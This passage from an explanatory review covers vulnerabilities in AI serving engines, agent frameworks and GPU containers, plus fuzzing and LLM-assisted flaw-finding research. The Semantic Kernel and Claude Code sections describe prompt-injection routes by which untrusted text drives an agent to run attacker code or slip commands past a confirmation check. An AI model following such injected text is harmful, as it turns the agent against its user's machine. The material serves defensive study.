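vLLM fixed this in version 0.26.0. Programmers call such a fault a race condition, because the result depends on which operation gets there first. Tests often miss race conditions, since an attempt with slightly different timing succeeds.

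The records give different severity ratings for the unchecked write. GitHub's record gives the original flaw a severity vector that works out to 8.8, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. NixOS lists the bypass at 6.3, with low impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, although the bypass leads to the same function. An attacker could probably crash the server. Running code is plausible, but the original advisory lists it only as a potential result, and neither record describes anyone doing it.

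### Six routes into one engine

On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC published a note, VU#281278, on six more flaws in SGLang. No patches were available at the time.

| CVE | Part of SGLang involved | What an attacker gains | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Loading an adapter from data in a request | Running commands | No login needed |
| CVE-2026-15971 | The "dumper", an optional subsystem | Running code | The operator has enabled it |
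| CVE-2026-15974 | Fetching a picture for a chat request | Internal web pages and local files | The server accepts pictures |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Replacing the model's weights | Running code | Weights in a malicious pickle file |
| CVE-2026-15977 | The server information page | Access keys and details of the encryption key file | Only an administrator key is set |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Sending weights to other machines | A full copy of the model | No access keys are set |

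Two of the six involve pickle. SGLang loads adapters with SafeUnpickler, which blocks functions on a forbidden list. PyTorch's restricted loader allows only functions on a permitted list. This is safer because Python and its packages contain a huge number of functions, and whoever writes a forbidden list has to think of every dangerous one. SGLang's list omitted at least one, and an attacker needs only one.

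PyTorch's new default doesn't prevent the weight-replacement flaw, because SGLang's code can fall back to `torch.load` with `weights_only` explicitly set to false, which turns the protection off. CERT/CC notes that SGLang's maintainers have begun replacing pickle in the engine's internal messages with msgpack, a format for plain data. However, the setting that allows pickle in those messages was still on by default in late July.

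Copying out the weights is the most distinctive of the six. Engines sometimes need to send weights to other machines, for instance when a training program and several servers need the same updated model. SGLang uses NCCL for this. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can use one route on the server to prepare a broadcast of the weights and another to start the transfer. If the operator has set no access keys, the server accepts both requests from anyone.

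The transfer would not take long. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, the 810-gigabyte model in vLLM's documentation would take

810 ÷ 1.25 = 648 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

Someone who runs a freely downloadable model loses little if it is stolen, because the thief could have downloaded it anyway, but a company that has spent months training its own model could lose most of that investment. The flaw is an administrative function without a password, and exploiting it is much like stealing from an unprotected customer database.

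An operator's exposure depends on what sits between the engine and its users. If the engine behind the shop's chatbot accepts connections only from the web application, a customer cannot ask it to load an adapter or broadcast its weights. The picture flaw is harder to contain this way, because an application that accepts pictures may pass a web address supplied by the customer straight to the engine. CERT/CC advises keeping these interfaces off untrusted networks and disabling any that are not in use.

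### From a sentence to a command

In the third route, the attacker needs only a way to influence the model's input, without a special file or access to the engine's interfaces. Microsoft (2026) traced such an attack through Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool and fills in "Paris" as the city. The tool keeps its hotel records in a component called the In-Memory Vector Store, and first discards the hotels in other cities. To do this, it pasted the city's name into a line of Python and passed the line to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. The important part of the line was:

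`x.city == 'Paris'`

Python treats Paris as text, not code, because it is in quotation marks. But the tool did not check whether the name contained a quotation mark. For the Italian city of L'Aquila, the line becomes `x.city == 'L'Aquila'`, so the text ends after the L and Python tries to read the rest as code. A traveller would get an error, but an attacker could write something after the quotation mark that Python accepts and runs.

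The developers of Semantic Kernel had foreseen this danger and added three defences. A validator accepted only a single expression of the expected kind, rejected expressions containing certain dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions before running the rest. The researchers got past all three with an expression of the expected form. It started from an ordinary Python object and followed links between types until it reached a function that runs commands, much as a malicious Jinja2 template can. Several of the names it used were missing from the forbidden list. With one prompt, the researchers then started the calculator program on the computer that hosted the agent.

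Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package. The new validator allows only listed kinds of expression and listed functions, and the only bare name it accepts is the one for the hotel record. The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum score, and classifies it as code injection, the most common type in Shifat and colleagues' count.

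Most of this flaw is conventional. If a travel website pasted the contents of its city field into `eval`, a visitor could attack it in the same way with no model involved. The fix is also conventional, and it works no matter how thoroughly an attacker fools the model.

The model passes the attacker's text to the tool. A visitor to the website has to type into the box, whereas an agent might take its instructions from an email or a hotel review that a stranger wrote weeks earlier. An attack through a model is less predictable than one through a text box, because the model may refuse the request or correct the strange city name. But this is a poor defence if the attacker can keep trying.

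Microsoft says that the model behaved as designed and that programmers should treat every value it can influence as coming from an attacker. This seems right for the hotel search.

### Tools the model should not have had

Microsoft's second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let the model call a function meant only for the developer's own code. Semantic Kernel lets an agent write and run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer in Microsoft's cloud. The function copies files from the sandbox to the machine where the agent runs. In the .NET version of the framework, someone had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. Exploiting the flaw required no malformed text.

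An attacker's prompt could therefore make the model create a harmful program inside the sandbox, where it could not damage the host, and then copy it to the host. The model supplied the destination, and the function did not check it. In Microsoft's example, the program went into the Windows folder whose programs start when a user signs in. A related function could copy private files from the host into the sandbox.

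Each call was well formed, so escaping quotation marks would not have helped. Microsoft removed the function from the model's list of tools and added a check that limits the destination to permitted folders. If an agent needs to save files on the host, untrusted text could still lead it to overwrite the wrong document in a permitted folder.

Coding agents face a similar problem because much of their work involves running commands. Claude Code asks the user for confirmation before running commands that might do harm, so it has to determine what a command will do. GitHub's *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command* (2026) reports an error in this step. The `find` command normally searches for files, but it can also start other programs. Claude Code misinterpreted some uses of it, so untrusted commands could run without confirmation.

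To exploit CVE-2026-24887 reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context, and a file in a downloaded project might have been enough. The model would then propose the attacker's command, and the faulty parser would let it through. Anthropic fixed the parser in version 2.0.72. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 and is classified as both OS command injection and code injection.

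### Below the engine: a container that escapes

Companies that rent out GPUs often put several customers on one machine. Each customer's software runs in a container, which packages a program with its files and isolates it from the rest of the machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, and it has to do part of this work outside the container with high privileges.

In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in that step. Its entry in CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) locates the fault in the hooks, small programs that the toolkit runs while a container is starting, and gives a severity score of 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company whose researchers found the flaw, explains the mechanism:

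1. A customer supplies a container image, which includes files and a list of environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start.
2. The toolkit starts a hook on the host machine, outside the container, with full privileges.
3. The hook inherits the environment variables from the customer's image.
4. One standard Linux variable tells a program to load an additional library of code as it starts. The hook obeys it and loads a library from the customer's own files.
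5. The customer's code now runs on the host with full privileges and can reach the data and models of everyone else on the machine.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts. The flaw doesn't involve a model, so a studio that rented GPUs to render films would have been exposed in the same way.

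Wiz, which sells cloud security, calls the flaw a systemic risk to AI and mentions thousands of affected organisations without explaining where this number comes from. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* accepts the score of 9.0 but rates the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical", because an attacker must already be able to run something in a container. That rating makes sense for a company that runs only its own containers, but it is less reassuring for a cloud provider, because every customer already has that access.

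The toolkit has had other serious flaws. Wiz had reported a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a race condition that could let an attacker run code by changing something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit acts on it. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores this flaw at 8.5. Wiz recommends that providers separate customers with a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines, as well as containers.

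GPU drivers also have conventional flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes an update for gaming and data-centre cards that fixed 14 such flaws on Windows and Linux. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 and was a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. By then the memory may hold other data, possibly put there by an attacker.

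### From a working attack to a rate

A single case can disprove a general assurance. CVE-2025-32434 showed that `weights_only` had not made every untrusted file safe to open. Microsoft's calculator demonstration and Wiz's escape are equally good evidence that those attacks worked on the versions in question. The evidence that a request can run code through vLLM's embeddings is weaker, because the advisory establishes the faulty write but presents code execution only as a possibility.

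Estimating how many systems are at risk is much harder. An agent was vulnerable to the hotel-search attack only if it used the Python version of Semantic Kernel before 1.39.4, kept its data in the In-Memory Vector Store, used the default filter with the search tool, and read text that an attacker could influence. If half of all agents built with the framework met each condition, independently of the others, about 6% would have been vulnerable. If a tenth met each one, the share would be 0.01%. Microsoft does not estimate any of these proportions. It mentions that the project has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, but people can star a project without using it.

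These cases are also a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish their failed attempts to break into a server. The six flaws reported in one note on SGLang may mean that its code is unusually weak, or that one person, Apoorv Dayal, examined it unusually closely.

The official records add little about real attacks. CISA's entries list no known exploitation of the NVIDIA flaw, the Semantic Kernel flaw or the vLLM flaw (CVE Program, *CVE-2025-62164*). But CISA made these assessments about 9 hours, 13 hours and four days after publication, respectively, which left little time for an attack to happen and even less for anyone to notice it.

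EPSS forecasts the chance that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Its October 2026 estimate for the NVIDIA flaw was 3.3%, higher than for about 88% of the vulnerabilities it covers. The estimate includes attempts anywhere in the world, so it doesn't show how likely a particular cloud provider's machines are to be attacked, or how many providers still run the old version.

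## Experiments with automated testing

Automated testing is less selective than case reports because a program applies the same procedure to hundreds of functions and records both failures and successes. Researchers have mainly tested AI software with fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for misbehaviour, and static analysis, which searches the source code for flaws without running it. Early experiments tested deep learning frameworks, where the misbehaviour is usually a crash. Later ones tested inference engines, where a slightly different answer may be the only sign of a flaw.

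### From a crash to a Python program

TensorFlow and PyTorch do their arithmetic in C and C++ routines called kernels, which are unrelated to operating system kernels. There is roughly one for each operation. A mistake in a kernel can corrupt memory, but hardly anyone calls a kernel directly. Users write Python, which passes their numbers through several layers, and any of these layers may reject a bad value before it reaches the kernel. A kernel crash is therefore a vulnerability only if there is a way to cause it from outside.

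Christou, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *IvySyn*, describe a fuzzer that starts at the bottom and works its way up:

1. IvySyn finds the kernels in the framework's source code and puts a wrapper around each one.
2. It runs the framework's own tests. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper takes over, with the program already in a realistic state.
3. The wrapper calls the kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. The C++ code states the type of each argument, so the wrapper can supply an empty array, an array with 15 dimensions or an enormous negative number in the right places.
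4. It logs the number of each combination it tries. After a crash, the last entry in the log identifies the input responsible.
5. IvySyn translates that input into Python, looks up the Python function that leads to the kernel, and writes a short program that calls it. It then runs the program to see whether it crashes too.

One of the faulty kernels counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. It wrote to an invalid memory address when given huge negative positions. IvySyn's Python program triggers this flaw with a single function call that takes six small arrays.

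Type information greatly improved the results. Atheris, a Google fuzzer that favours inputs which reach new code, found a median of 35 crashes in 308 TensorFlow kernels. When Christou and colleagues gave it IvySyn's type information, it found 59. IvySyn itself found 71 and took about 9 hours, compared with 85 for the improved Atheris.

Over all their experiments, the results were as follows:

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Total |
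|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels fuzzed | 412 | 747 | 1,159 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 | 184 |
| Crashes repeated from Python | 86 | 49 | 135 |

IvySyn, an automated testing tool, helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch find and fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVEs. IvySyn could not reproduce another 49 crashes from Python. Of these, 31 were in PyTorch kernels that no Python function leads to, so an outsider may be unable to reach them.

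Most of the flaws were fairly mild. Twenty-two of the 39 CVEs concern aborts, in which TensorFlow is designed to stop when it detects an impossible value. An abort could take down a server, but it doesn't let anyone read or change memory. Of the crashes that Christou and colleagues reproduced from Python, a fifth (27) might let an attacker do so. The attacker would also need an application that passes arrays from strangers to the framework. A customer who types a question into the shop's chatbot doesn't choose the shape of an array, although vLLM's embeddings feature did let its users choose it.

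### Rules from old flaws

IvySyn's developers chose their awkward values after reading about 240 TensorFlow CVEs. *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, turned this kind of reading into a method for another fuzzer, Orion. The paper covers 376 past vulnerabilities, 278 of them from TensorFlow's security advisories. PyTorch had only four CVEs at the time, so the other 98 came from problems that users had reported on GitHub.

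For each vulnerability, the researchers noted the cause, the argument that triggered it and that argument's type. They sorted the causes into 33 categories and wrote 13 rules for altering inputs. Two rules cover half of the old vulnerabilities. One fills an array with extreme values (107 cases), and the other gives a function arrays whose shapes don't match (85 cases).

Orion creates a mismatch by removing a dimension from one array and adding one to the next, or the reverse. For example, a TensorFlow function that looks up positions in sorted lists expects two arrays with two dimensions each. When Orion gave it one array with three dimensions and one with two, the program crashed.

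Orion found 135 suspected vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1. The developers confirmed 76, of which 69 were new, and had fixed seven when the paper was written. Only five of the 76 came from mismatched shapes, while 59 came from the simplest rules, which use very large, zero or negative numbers as inputs. TensorFlow's developers had been repairing flaws of this type for years, but they had presumably fixed the functions named in each report and left similar functions unchanged.

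A search based on old flaws will tend to find similar ones, and no single fuzzer found every flaw. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues report in their summary that Orion found 90% more vulnerabilities in PyTorch than DeepRel, an older fuzzer. That figure holds for version 1.7.0, where Orion found 38 and DeepRel found 20, but in version 1.8.0 Orion found 34 and DeepRel found 75. Twenty-eight of Orion's confirmed flaws were in functions meant for TensorFlow's own developers, which are usually harder for an attacker to reach.

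### Why static analysis missed them

Static analysis did much worse in a 2023 test. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues collected 410 changes that had fixed known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch and two smaller libraries. They ran five free tools on the affected files from before each fix, looked for warnings about the lines that the fix changed, and checked the matches by hand.

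Flawfinder found five of the vulnerabilities. RATS found three, two of which Flawfinder also found. Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang static analyzer found none. According to the list of affected files, the five tools together found 6 of the 410 vulnerabilities, or 1.5%. The researchers give the total as five in one place and four in another, and they write 5 out of 410 as 0.01% instead of 1.2%.

At least one of the successes looks like luck. TensorFlow's developers had raised the memory for certain threads from 2 to 8 megabytes. Flawfinder had flagged the line for an unrelated reason. The line calls a function named `StrCat`, which is also the name of a text-joining function that Microsoft has banned as unsafe.

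Flawfinder and RATS compare the code with a list of more than 200 risky functions. But vulnerabilities in these libraries usually come from a missing check on a value passed from Python. One TensorFlow function reads the third dimension of an array without checking that the array has three. No single line of the function looks dangerous, so to find the flaw, a tool would have to follow the array from the Python call into the C++ code and recognize which of TensorFlow's own commands count as checks.

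The other three tools can follow a program's steps to some extent, but they lacked rules for these libraries. Cppcheck, for example, missed a memory leak in a TensorFlow function that reads PNG images. The function released its memory in its last step, but if an image was malformed, a check ended the function before that step. Cppcheck's analysis was too simple to follow the early exit, and it had no rule identifying the TensorFlow function that releases the memory.

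Shiri Harzevili and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study, in which such tools found 20% to 53% of the vulnerabilities in ordinary programs. The true difference is probably smaller, because the earlier study used CVE records, while theirs counted any kind of software defect as a vulnerability, including performance problems that these tools don't look for. Still, the test gives a good reason not to trust a clean report from a general-purpose scanner on a deep learning framework.

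### Bugs that don't crash

A fuzzer needs no list of risky functions. It can send the array with too few dimensions and see the program crash, but this only works for flaws that cause crashes. Liu and colleagues, who sorted 929 bugs in inference engines, found that about a third had some other symptom:

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
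| A feature fails | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

The 1% figure for silent errors is misleadingly low because Liu and colleagues used this label only for hidden faults inside the engine, such as when a conversion tool writes a damaged model file without a warning. They counted wrong answers returned without an error as unexpected output, although users get no warning of these either. Unexpected output made up 18% of the bugs that appeared while the engine was running a model.

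Even that figure probably misses the errors that are hardest to notice. In 102 of the bugs the engine produced the wrong text, and most of these were easy to notice. The text was garbled in 37 cases, meaningless in 20, much too long or short in 15, and repetitive in 13. In the remaining 17, the answers varied between engines or settings even with randomness turned off. The data come from problems that people had reported on GitHub and developers had closed by December 2024, and a user who receives a fluent answer with one wrong number is unlikely to report a bug in the engine.

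Liu and colleagues attributed 39 cases to concurrency (work that overlaps in time) and 11 to cache management, together about 5% of the causes they recorded. In the engine llama.cpp, for example, requests running at the same time shared a variable that helped choose the next word, so each could affect which words were chosen for the others.

IvySyn could not have found this kind of bug. It skipped 80 of TensorFlow's 669 kernels because they share data between calls, which would have interfered with its tests. In an inference engine, much of the important code shares data between requests.

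### Many valid requests as one input

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built to test that shared machinery. GRIEF sends only valid requests, varying which ones arrive together and when.

Its basic input is a trace, a timetable of what several customers do. A short invented one might look like this:

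| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send request 1, a long prompt from family A |
| 3 ms | Send request 2, a short prompt from family B |
| 40 ms | Cancel request 1 |
| 41 ms | Send request 3, also from family A |

All requests in a family have identical text, so GRIEF can send the same prompt alone, alongside many others, or just after a cancellation, and attribute a changed answer to the server instead of the prompt. It also controls how much opening text two families share, which determines whether the engine should reuse cached blocks between them.

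GRIEF alters its traces in three ways:

- **Timing.** It keeps the events but shifts them by small amounts, so that two requests fall into the same batch or one arrives while the engine is clearing its cache.
- **Events.** It adds, removes or changes requests, cancellations, disconnections and pauses. This exercises the code that cleans up after a customer leaves.
- **Splicing.** It joins parts of several traces, then corrects the times, renumbers the requests and deletes any cancellation whose request is missing.

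A more targeted kind of splicing takes a part of one trace that fills the cache and places it just before a burst of requests from another trace. GRIEF picks such parts by monitoring the server's response times, memory use and cache activity. This makes it a "greybox" fuzzer, one that uses some information about what happens inside the program.

### Telling a flaw from noise

A busy server is sometimes slow for harmless reasons, and a correct engine can word the same answer in two ways. GRIEF therefore checks a suspicious trace in up to three stages.

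The first stage checks for problems a customer could observe, such as a request that never finishes, a long wait for the first word, or a damaged answer. It also checks for cache memory that the server fails to recover. Anything odd goes into a queue but does not yet count as a finding.

In the second stage, GRIEF replays the trace with the model's randomness turned off. If the answer changes, it goes to the first token that differs, because everything after that point depends on the earlier choice. It then compares the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave the two tokens during the replay:

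Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token.

The difference is harmless if the original token was among the N likeliest tokens in the replay and Δ is below a tolerance ε. Otherwise GRIEF treats it as real. Here are two cases with invented numbers, taking N as 5 and ε as 0.5:

| | Harmless difference | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | "big" | "Friday" |
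| Replay's token | "large" | "Monday" |
| Replay's probability for its own token | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Replay's probability for the original token | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Δ | −0.89 − (−0.94) = 0.05 | −0.11 − (−6.91) = 6.80 |

In the first case, the two words were almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference could have changed which one the model chose. In the second, the model running normally would almost never have written "Friday", so something other than rounding probably influenced the original answer. The rule is deliberately cautious about reporting flaws, so GRIEF would dismiss a real one if another customer's data changed the model's word from "large" to "big".

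The third stage works only on engines that report what they do with each cache block. GRIEF looks for signs of a mix-up, such as two adapters using the same block or two different contents sharing one fingerprint. It files a finding only if the problem recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs, for example four out of five. This stage can detect a mix-up before it changes anyone's answer.

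### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed by the engines' developers and two with CVEs. Their breakdown lists only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or mixed-up state | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Abnormal performance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

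The University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (2026) mentions 16, so the count had apparently risen again by July 2026.

One of the performance flaws let a single customer nearly stop vLLM from serving everyone else. Eight other customers kept sending requests and normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. The attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other customers' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and waiting times returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

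Zhao and colleagues report that waiting time increased by a factor of 1,361. The ratio of the two medians is about 1,550, and none of the other waiting times they list produces 1,361 either. Any such ratio also understates the damage because it excludes the requests that never received a token.

The attacker's request increased the CPU's work for every token, and the operating system repeatedly suspended the engine core, the process that schedules all users' requests. The GPU sat idle during these suspensions, so other users were not simply queued behind a slow request. Limiting simultaneous requests would not have helped, because the attacker never had more than one running.

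The crash in SGLang required several conditions at once. The 53-event trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and six requests for one of those adapters within a few milliseconds. The server could handle each condition separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually loaded, and an internal check stopped the server.

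The crash came some time after the requests that led to it, so the log showed normal operation and successful responses until the end. An operator would have had trouble finding the cause without the complete trace. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the trace brought down a fresh server in about ten seconds.

### How one user's cache changes another's answer

To produce the next token, each layer of the model takes a weighted average of the values that the KV cache holds for earlier tokens. In an invented example with two earlier tokens, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the values are 2 and 4:

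0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6.

If the second value is left over from another customer's request and is 14 instead of 4, the result is 5.6. Because 5.6 is a valid number, the engine cannot detect the error and continues, and the model may produce a different word. The customer still receives a fluent answer, and the server records the request as successful.

vLLM uses hashes to recognise text it has already cached. Vulners lists a 2025 flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-25183, that let an attacker construct a text with the same hash as a different text. vLLM could then reuse the wrong cached blocks, interfering with later answers.

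GRIEF's best-documented case, CVE-2026-7141, involves data left in reused blocks. A request of 17 tokens leaves 15 places unused in its second block, and these may still contain a previous user's numbers. The engine is supposed to ignore them by giving them a weight of zero. But according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141*, leftover infinities and invalid numbers could leak into the calculation. In computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number" rather than zero, so a zero weight doesn't cancel an infinity.

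To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues tested a model on school mathematics problems run alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside an attacker's request that set off the flaw. They repeated each test ten times. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 every time when the problem ran alone. Alongside the attacker's request, it answered 63 every time, leaving out the first 24. Normal requests did not change its answers.

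### The disputed CVE

It is now unclear whether this case is a vulnerability. The August version of the GCVE (2026) record marks it as disputed. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* adds that the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and quotes a third party who thinks vLLM's normal batching could explain the changed answers.

Batching can change a model's answer because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in ordinary double precision gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two are added first. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the size and shape of the batch, and therefore on who else is using the server. If two words are almost equally likely, rounding may change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

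Some of Zhao and colleagues' own evidence fits this explanation well. In the baby-outfit problem, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2". That looks like the sort of near-tie that GRIEF's second check would filter out, but the paper gives no log-probabilities for it. The researchers also replaced the attacker's text with two unrelated texts, and the wrong answers stayed identical to the last character. They take this as evidence that the attacker's words do not leak into the answer. But if leftovers from the attacker's request had caused the wrong answers, different leftovers would probably have had different effects, whereas batches of the same shape would round in the same way.

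On the other hand, normal requests did not change the answers, although they may have produced batches of a different shape and so are not a perfect control. Zhao and colleagues also say the developers reproduced and acknowledged all seven flaws of this type. In a third example, the model began with the wrong answer, 3,200, before doing any reasoning, which is harder to explain as a choice between synonyms.

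Wiping every block before reuse and repeating the same timetable would be a more decisive experiment. If the answer returned to 87, leftover data caused the change. For now, CVE-2026-7141 is weak evidence that one customer's data can reach another's answer. The older hash flaw is better evidence because it demonstrably makes the engine fetch the wrong blocks.

### A known failure in a new place?

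Most of the flaws GRIEF found are of familiar types. MITRE's *vllm KV Block kv_cache_interface.py has_mamba_layers uninitialized resource* (2026) classifies the disputed flaw as CWE-908, the use of an uninitialised resource, and 27 of the 410 library vulnerabilities in the static analysis test were of the same type. The SGLang crash occurred because the scheduler's internal state became inconsistent. Cloud companies have long used the term "noisy neighbour" for a customer who slows down the others. The remedies are also familiar: clearing memory before reusing it, keeping one list of adapters instead of two, and limiting how much work a request can cause.

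The argument for a new class is that the failure is hard to recognise. If a bank's website shows a customer someone else's balance, anyone who compares the page with the database can see the error. A language model's answer has no such reference, and even a correct engine may answer the same question differently at different times. GRIEF therefore has to check how improbable the original word was, and its designers must choose a value for ε. The dispute over CVE-2026-7141 is about whether there is a flaw at all, which is seldom still in doubt after months when a program writes past the end of an array.

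These seem best described as old isolation and concurrency failures that are hard to detect in a new way. As with prompt injection, the weakness type in the record doesn't show what is new. An operator who reads "uninitialized resource" will expect a crash or a leak, not wrong arithmetic.

### A small model and eight hours

The searches used a model with only half a billion weights on a single powerful GPU. For the mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues used a larger model with eight billion weights. A small model answers quickly, so the fuzzer can try many traces in eight hours. But companies often spread large models over several GPUs, and these runs did not test the code that coordinates the GPUs.

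The model's size probably also affects the slowdown. A small model needs very little GPU time per token, so extra work on the processor soon takes up most of the total time. With a model a hundred times larger, the same extra work might increase the waiting time by a much smaller proportion. Zhao and colleagues argue that failures on a fast, lightly loaded server show that the engine itself is fragile. The failures do show that the flaws exist, but not that 1,361 is a typical figure.

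The paper does not compare GRIEF with a simpler fuzzer that sends random traffic. GRIEF needed fewer than 200 attempts to crash SGLang, so random requests might have crashed it too. For the mathematics problems, the paper gives examples but not the share of answers that changed, which an operator would need to judge the risk. The attacker in these experiments cannot choose a victim or dictate the wrong answer.

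## Experiments in which language models search for flaws or prove their absence

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if the program visibly misbehaves, and a static analysis tool finds only what its rules describe. A language model can work more like a human reviewer, reading code to work out its purpose and following a value from one file to another. It can also write mathematical proofs about code. Researchers have tried both on software that AI systems depend on, but have published much more on the general-purpose parts than the AI-specific ones.

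### From LLaMA-Factory to ms-swift

InfraScope takes a vulnerability disclosed in one project and looks for its equivalent in others. Dong and colleagues built it from three agents after surveying 688 repositories and finding that AI projects repeated one another's mistakes.

In the main example, CVE-2025-53002 in LLaMA-Factory is used to find the matching flaw in ms-swift. The LLaMA-Factory flaw lets an adapter's location reach `torch.load` unchecked.

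The first agent describes the flaw without relying on LLaMA-Factory's function names: an outsider controls the location of a file, that location is passed from the web page to the code that loads models, and no step in between makes the file safe to open. The agent also maps the projects that InfraScope might search, assigning each file one or more jobs from a fixed list, such as loading a model or running the user interface, and using CodeQL to record which parts of the program call which. InfraScope then picks the projects most similar to LLaMA-Factory. ms-swift was a good candidate because 65% of the module types found in at least one of the two projects appear in both.

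The second agent inspects the code, starting with modules that do the same job as the faulty ones, then modules that call them or that they call, and finally the rest. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent keeps a separate record of the files it has read and the ideas it has rejected. In ms-swift, it followed the adapter's location from the training page into the text of a command, then into the program that the command starts, which calls `torch.load`.

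The third agent checks whether the suspected flaw is real. It compares each step with the code and decides whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, could do so only under certain conditions, or could not reach it. If an attack looks possible, the agent writes one and tries it in an isolated container.

### Twenty-four out of thirty-one

Dong and colleagues gave InfraScope eight disclosed flaws and 20 projects to search. They compared it with Claude Code, which received the same flaws and a general instruction to look for similar ones, and with Vulnhalla, which runs CodeQL and has a model filter its warnings. All the experiments used the model DeepSeek-V3.2, even inside Claude Code, so they compare the software around the model and don't test Anthropic's models.

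| | InfraScope | Claude Code | Vulnhalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws reported | 31 | 64 | 26 |
| Real | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| False | 7 | 39 | 16 |
| Tokens used | 51.7 million | 384.4 million | 14.7 million |
| Tokens per real flaw | 2.2 million | 15.4 million | 1.5 million |

InfraScope found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code did, using less than a seventh of the tokens. Vulnhalla used even fewer tokens, both in total and per real flaw, but more than half of its reports were wrong. InfraScope's main advantage is that maintainers waste little time on false reports.

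All three tools missed most of the 69 real flaws that the researchers counted. InfraScope found 35% and Claude Code 36%. These shares are probably too high, because the 20 projects may contain flaws that nobody has found. The three tools' correct reports add up to 59, so at least ten of the 69 flaws must have been found another way, perhaps in longer runs.

Many of InfraScope's misses were in GPT-SoVITS, a speech program with many similar web pages that pass users' text into commands. InfraScope stopped after three rounds of inspection, before opening the relevant files. When allowed more rounds, it reported the flaws after the eighth, at about three times the cost.

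Most of the false reports came with a working demonstration. For example, InfraScope showed that a user of IsaacSim, a robot simulator, could run code through a notebook. But notebooks exist to run their users' code, so the user had gained nothing. An automatic test can show that code runs, but someone has to decide whether the user was allowed to run it.

The researchers judged for themselves which reports were real, and there is less outside confirmation. InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had received CVEs. The total includes flaws in OpenClaw, a popular agent program that checks commands against a list of approved ones. InfraScope started from a known way to hide a second command inside quotation marks. The check treated the hidden command as text, but the operating system ran it. InfraScope found two related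 flaws by itself and a third only after the researchers corrected its map of the project by hand.

### The same search for an attacker

An attacker could follow the same procedure. Mapping all 20 projects used about 3.75 million tokens and cost $0.63 at DeepSeek's prices. If the rest of the search cost as much per token, the whole experiment cost about $9, or less than 40 cents for each real flaw. This is a rough estimate, but an attacker could afford the search even if it cost ten times as much.

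The attacker also has an easier job than the maintainers. An attacker needs only one unrepaired project and can try again in private after a false lead, while maintainers have to check everything and then write a fix. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope so that maintainers could search before attackers do, but they measured how many tokens it used, not how many hours it took, so their results don't show how much time a maintainer has.

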